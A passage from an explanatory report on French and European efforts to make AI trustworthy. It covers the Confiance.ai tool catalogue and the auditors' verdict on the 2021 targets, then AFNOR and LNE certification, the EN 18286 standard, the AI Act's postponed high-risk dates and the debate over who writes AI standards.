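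In 2025 the partners launched the European Trustworthy AI Association, a non-profit body of companies, laboratories and start-ups, to maintain the catalogue. It continues to update the open-source tools and guidelines. The French government had announced it that February as a planned foundation, with partners including the German AI research centre DFKI, the German technical association VDE and a computer research institute in Montreal. SystemX and the engineering school CentraleSupélec also started a specialised master's course in trustworthy AI, which had 12 students in its first year.

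The one large gap in the catalogue is generative AI, which the programme did not address as a subject, although its researchers used image generators in cases such as Air Liquide's. Its methods mostly suit a model with a defined task, such as recognising a bad weld. Engineers cannot define a comparable operating range for a language model that answers any question. SystemX lists language models among the subjects for follow-up research.

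There is still little evidence of adoption in 2025 and 2026. The clearest case is Air Liquide's use of NeuralDE. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on railways, cites definitions by Juliette Mattioli of Thales and other Confiance.ai contributors, and proposes a system to check continuously whether a model is still robust and within its operating range. The paper shows that the programme's ideas have reached railway engineers, but it does not report results from a working train.

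### The 2021 targets and the auditors' verdict

The ministry gave the second phase of the strategy measurable targets in November 2021. The most ambitious was to capture 10 to 15 per cent of the world market for embedded AI by 2025. The ministry did not define that market, but it cited forecasts that sales of embedded AI chips alone would exceed 50 billion dollars by then. Based on that figure, French companies would have needed sales of at least 5 to 7.5 billion dollars a year to meet the target.

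| Target set in 2021 | What the Cour des comptes reported in November 2025 |
|---|---|
| 10 to 15 per cent of the world embedded AI market by 2025 | No market share given; the situation of embedded AI "remains fragile" |
| Four demonstrators, in cars, aircraft, factories and energy, by the end of 2022 | No tally in its review of embedded and trustworthy AI |
| Three or four software platforms of European scale, for embedded or trustworthy AI | Confiance.ai's components are online; the impact of DeepGreen, a newer platform, is still to be assessed |

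The state had stopped using these targets to guide its strategy well before the deadline. In 2024 it adopted four new indicators for the whole strategy, none of which measures market share. The indicator for embedded, energy-efficient and trustworthy AI is the total that French AI start-ups raise from investors, which is also the indicator for generative AI. A large investment in a chatbot company would therefore raise the indicator for trustworthy AI even if no manufacturer had bought any testing tools.

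The auditors found that large companies are adopting embedded AI quickly. They also found that several French hardware makers are among the best placed in Europe, but struggle to stand out from foreign competitors and to raise money. French factories can buy their chips abroad, so they could use far more embedded AI without French suppliers gaining much.

The auditors are more positive about trustworthy AI, where they call the progress real. They mostly cite institutions, namely European testing facilities in which France takes part and a national institute for AI evaluation and security. These may help companies later, but they are not sales. In 2021 the ministry promised real-world trials of Confiance.ai's tools. The auditors' list of spending on embedded, energy-efficient and trustworthy AI has no separate line for these trials, although another budget may have paid for some.

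The programme's backers have described its results more boldly. In March 2024 Bruno Bonnell, who ran the state's France 2030 investment plan, said the aim had been to turn excellent research into industrial leadership, and called the results significant. He cited research projects and a better climate of trust, but no contracts or exports. The partners could test the industrial claim more directly by publishing the cost of qualifying an AI component before and after they adopted the method. Even a large saving would not be limited to French companies, because the partners made much of the catalogue open source and German or American manufacturers can download it too.

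## How far have standards and certification come?

Confiance.ai's tools can measure how many more mistakes a camera makes in fog. A manufacturer also needs to know how many mistakes are too many, and whether a safety authority will accept the measurement. Standards and certificates could settle both questions, but for AI they had settled little by early December 2026. The Commission had cited one harmonised standard for the AI Act's high-risk systems, and it covers how a company organises its work. LNE's French certificate covers much the same thing. Most of the high-risk duties do not apply until December 2027 or August 2028.

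### From a legal requirement to a product on sale

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness. For software that decides which emergency patients a doctor should see first, for example, the Act does not specify whether one dangerous misjudgement in a thousand would be appropriate, or how to count such misjudgements.

The Commission then asks standards bodies to supply the detail. In May 2023 it sent a request to CEN and CENELEC, two private European associations whose members are national bodies such as AFNOR. *Plateforme de normalisation de l’IA*, a report by Hub France IA, an association of French AI companies and users, lists the request's ten subjects: risk management, data quality, record keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment.

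Experts from the national bodies write the drafts in a joint committee, JTC 21. The countries then comment and vote on them. For the standard on quality management, this stage ran from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026, according to Adam Leon Smith in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*.

A finished standard has no special legal effect at first. According to its *General FAQ*, the European Commission checks whether the standard accurately reflects the law and, if so, cites it in the Official Journal. Following the standard then gives a presumption of conformity, as with EN 1078 for cycle helmets.

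The last step before sale is the conformity assessment. Depending on the system, the provider does it alone or uses a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has approved to carry out these assessments.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Recruitment, credit scoring, exam marking and most other uses that the Act lists | The provider |
| Biometric systems, such as facial recognition | The provider or a notified body, if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards; otherwise a notified body |
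| Medical devices, lifts and similar products under EU safety law | Generally the notified body that already has to assess the product |

Hub France IA wrongly told French companies that every high-risk system would have to go through a notified body. A small maker of recruitment software, for example, can avoid the cost of an outside audit. Providers of biometric systems cannot choose to assess themselves, because the standards that would allow it are missing.

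The AI Act puts aircraft, trains and cars on a separate list. Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the official text of the Act's recent amendments, confirms that only a handful of the Act's articles apply to them. The EU has to write the AI requirements into the laws for each sector instead. A harmonised standard under the AI Act would therefore give Airbus no direct presumption of conformity for flight-control software. The critical systems that inspired the French policy depend mostly on their own safety authorities, although those authorities may draw on the AI standards.

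### AFNOR's mandate and roadmap

France had started work on standards before the Commission made its request. Under the *Grand Défi*, the state gave AFNOR 1.2 million euros to prepare standards for certifying critical systems that use AI. That is less than 3 per cent of Confiance.ai's initial budget. However, writing standards costs far less than building software, and companies pay most of the experts.

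AFNOR's roadmap probably dates from spring 2022, one of two reported dates. Hub France IA gives the other, March 2021, which is probably a slip for March 2022. It cannot be right because AFNOR based the roadmap on a consultation of 260 French AI organisations that ActuIA places in the summer of 2021. In spring 2022 Vedel was in his last months as coordinator, but the General Secretariat for Investment led the challenge.

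The roadmap has six areas. The first is trust, which AFNOR divided into security, safety, explainability, robustness, transparency and fairness. It wanted each to have a definition, technical requirements and measurements. The second is governance, meaning the systems companies use to manage quality and risk. The third is oversight and reporting, so that a person can take over when an AI system leaves its normal operating range and companies report serious incidents quickly.

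The fourth area is the skills of certification bodies, since a certificate is worth little if the inspector doesn't understand neural networks. The fifth is digital tools, above all simulation. A simulator can replay a near-collision a thousand times with small changes, but engineers need a way to show that simulated rain affects a camera as real rain would. The sixth is making standards easier to find and use.

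AFNOR's plan for governance only partly succeeded. It hoped that two international standards then in preparation, ISO 42001 on AI management and ISO 23894 on AI risk, might become harmonised European standards, but JTC 21 wrote a separate standard for quality management, EN 18286. ISO 42001 helps an organisation manage AI in line with its own objectives, whereas "quality" in EN 18286 means compliance with the whole Act, as Smith explains.

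### Why French companies wanted to help write the rules

Hub France IA names two pieces of European work that France led, one on the characteristics of trustworthy AI and one on a catalogue of AI risks. The work on characteristics closely matches the first area of AFNOR's roadmap. It is hard to establish how much French text was kept. The Hub was AFNOR's partner in a project to recruit companies for this work, so it had a reason to stress French influence. Outsiders can't compare the drafts because all projects under way are confidential, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025).

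The Hub says companies benefit from taking part in the committee because they learn early how engineers will interpret the law and can influence the details that will in effect become their requirements. For example, JTC 21 might have to choose between a robustness test that blurs images and one that uses new photographs taken in bad weather. If it chose the first, a company already running that test would save months of work, while a competitor would have to start again.

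The state makes the same argument on a national scale. In his foreword to the French government's *Stratégie française de normalisation 2025-2030*, Sébastien Martin, the minister delegate for industry, writes that whoever writes standards shapes markets. According to the strategy, France holds the fourth-largest number of standards secretariats in the world. The strategy sets a target of writing strategic standards in less than twelve months by 2030, whereas EN 18286 took more than three years from the Commission's request to publication.

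### What LNE certifies

LNE created its own voluntary certificate without waiting for Europe. In 2020 it brought together AI developers, evaluators and users to write the requirements, which apply to any company that builds machine-learning systems. Guillaume Avrin, who succeeded Vedel as national coordinator, came from LNE. According to the French government, he was also the first French AI expert to obtain a qualification from Cofrac, which accredits laboratories and certifiers.

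LNE's *Certification of processes for AI* describes the four processes that its auditors examine:

- **Design:** turning a customer's needs into a specification.
- **Development:** building a version that is ready for evaluation, including the choice of data and the training.
- **Evaluation:** checking the system against its specification before use, with suitable tests and measures.
- **Maintenance:** making sure that the system still meets the specification once it is in service.

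LNE studies the company's documents, then audits the company. A review committee examines the file before LNE decides. Auditors return after 12 and 24 months, and the company must renew the certificate after three years, according to LNE's brochure *Certification de processus pour l'intelligence artificielle*.

LNE quotes three satisfied clients, none of which makes trains or aircraft: the road builder Colas, the data laboratory of the bank Crédit Agricole, and the consultancy Axionable. Colas says certification reassured potential customers of its Infracare product. Crédit Agricole calls it an essential step in preparing for the AI Act. These are testimonials on a sales page, so they give little indication of how many contracts the certificate helped to win.

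LNE says that the certificate sets no requirements for the AI functions. A company could, for example, specify that its software must find 90 per cent of the cracks in a bridge, choose its data carefully, and run proper tests that show the software finds 91 per cent. An auditor could rightly certify the process, but a bridge owner would still have to decide whether missing one crack in eleven is safe.

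The certificate still helps buyers, who would otherwise struggle to find out whether a supplier keeps test data separate from training data or checks its software after installation. But the brochure exaggerates when it says that certified companies show they meet their customers' requirements for performance, security and ethics. A buyer who wants evidence about a particular system would do better to commission an evaluation. LNE also offers these, and had carried out more than 950 by March 2024.

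### One European standard, and why the others are late

CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026, and the Commission cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. It was the first standard for the AI Act to be cited there, and no other appears to have been cited by early December.

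CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says the standard "changes everything", which overstates its effect. The standard helps providers meet Article 17 of the Act, which requires a quality management system. It covers governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle. Like LNE's certificate, it concerns the organisation more than the product. The maker of the emergency-room software could follow it in full and still have no agreed level of accuracy to meet. Standards on risk management, cybersecurity and logging are among those still to come.

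The standards were delayed partly because work on them began before the Act was final. When the Commission sent its request in May 2023, the European Parliament had not yet voted on its version of the Act, and the institutions reached a political agreement only that December. The Commission then amended the request in January 2025. The experts therefore spent much of the first two years working from a text that was still changing. They also had to agree on how to measure properties such as robustness and bias, and Vedel thought the methods for doing so were still taking shape.

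In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC took exceptional measures, asking JTC 21 to form a small group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) gave the last quarter of 2026 as the target for making the standards available.

### The new dates for high-risk AI

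On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties as part of its "digital omnibus", a package of changes to EU digital law. Negotiators agreed on the AI part on 7 May 2026. The amending regulation entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, six days before many of the duties would have begun.

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date | Delay |
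|---|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| AI in medical devices, lifts and similar products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

The Commission had proposed that the duties begin once standards or other guidance were available, and on these two dates at the latest. Negotiators instead fixed the two dates, whether or not the standards are ready. This gives companies certainty, but the public will not be protected earlier if the standards are finished sooner. If the standards are late again, companies will have to show compliance without them.

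The regulation also requires the Commission to request standards that help manufacturers satisfy the AI Act and the relevant product law together. It extends some relief from paperwork, which small firms already had, to companies with fewer than 750 employees that stay within certain financial limits. Providers of any AI system, not only high-risk ones, may now process sensitive personal data when they strictly need it to correct harmful bias, subject to safeguards.

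France had argued in the Council for fixed dates. The French Senate's European affairs committee agreed, according to its rapporteurs Morin-Desailly and Daniel (2026) in *L’omnibus numérique européen*. They thought a delay had become necessary because companies had neither standards nor practical guides. They also called the delay a relative failure of European decision-making, and recalled that France had warned during the negotiations on the Act that the timetable was barely tenable. France Digitale, an association of 2,000 digital companies, told them that its members had already started preparing for the original rules.

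The committee was more critical of how the EU made the change. In *Proposition de résolution européenne*, the draft resolution they wrote for the committee, Morin-Desailly and Daniel (2026) regret the haste, the lack of an impact assessment and the risk that the digital industry would dictate the rules. They also object to moving machinery to the same list as aircraft and cars. An AI safety system on a factory robot will now depend mainly on machinery law, and the senators say nobody can tell without an impact assessment whether that law protects workers equally well.

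### Who writes the standards, and for whom?

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that studies lobbying, argues that large companies have too much influence in JTC 21. It complained to the European Ombudsman, who opened an inquiry in 2025, as the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI standards process faces probe* (2025) reported. According to CADE's *EU Ombudswoman investigates transparency in AI standards process*, the group told the Ombudsman that CEN and CENELEC need not publish participants' names or meeting minutes, and that the Commission had not ensured a balance of interests.

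The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) says that transparency is a key principle of standards bodies and part of the code of conduct that binds every participant. The Commission has also said that participants share the minutes among themselves, but that data protection and copyright prevent wider publication.

A better reply to the charge of dominance is that seventeen outside organisations, including trade unions and equality bodies, have partner or liaison status in JTC 21, according to Smith. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) reports that the consumer organisation ANEC helped to draft EN 18286 from the beginning. But these organisations can only comment on a draft standard, while the countries vote. People outside the committee also cannot count how many of the national experts work for large companies, because the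 experts' names are secret. On 27 November 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for greater transparency, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). Publishing the experts' employers would be a simple way to test the charge.

Small companies have a more basic problem with time and money. If one employee of a ten-person start-up spends a day a week on standards, the company loses 2 per cent of its working time, while the same day would be negligible for a multinational. In workshops that AFNOR and Hub France IA held in 2022 and 2023, AI suppliers said that small firms could hardly afford to buy standards and put them into practice. Some participants struggled even to work out which documents applied to them.

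AFNOR had published its roadmap before those workshops. At the time, Patrick Bezombes, who chaired the French AI standards committee, said that taking part was not reserved for large groups and that start-ups and smaller firms had to make their voices heard, ActuIA reported. The state helps to pay for participation through the research tax credit. The amended Act also requires the quality management system to be proportionate to the size of the company. These measures reduce the burden, but the national strategy acknowledges that the standards system still depends partly on selling its documents. The European Ombudsman notes that the EU's Court of Justice has found an overriding public interest in disclosing finished harmonised standards. That finding should make them easier to read without paying.

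Corporate Europe Observatory's deepest objection is that engineers will decide questions of rights. *Big Tech's influence on EU AI standards raises concerns* quotes its researcher Bram Vranken, who calls it "deeply problematic" to delegate public policy on AI to a private body. If recruitment software shortlisted 30 per cent of male applicants and 24 per cent of equally qualified women, a standard that accepted this gap would set how much unequal treatment women must tolerate, even if its drafters presented the figure as a technical threshold.

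The Commission answers that it reviews each standard before citing it and can refuse to cite it. The Act also lets it write its own "common specifications" if the standards are inadequate. A presumption of conformity also doesn't stop a rejected applicant from suing under discrimination law. These safeguards work only if the reviewers can recognise a questionable choice in a technical document, and the European Ombudsman has asked whether the Commission has the expertise. About three months passed between the adoption of EN 18286 and its citation. A standard on bias will be harder to review, because the Commission must judge whether its statistical measure matches what the law means by discrimination.
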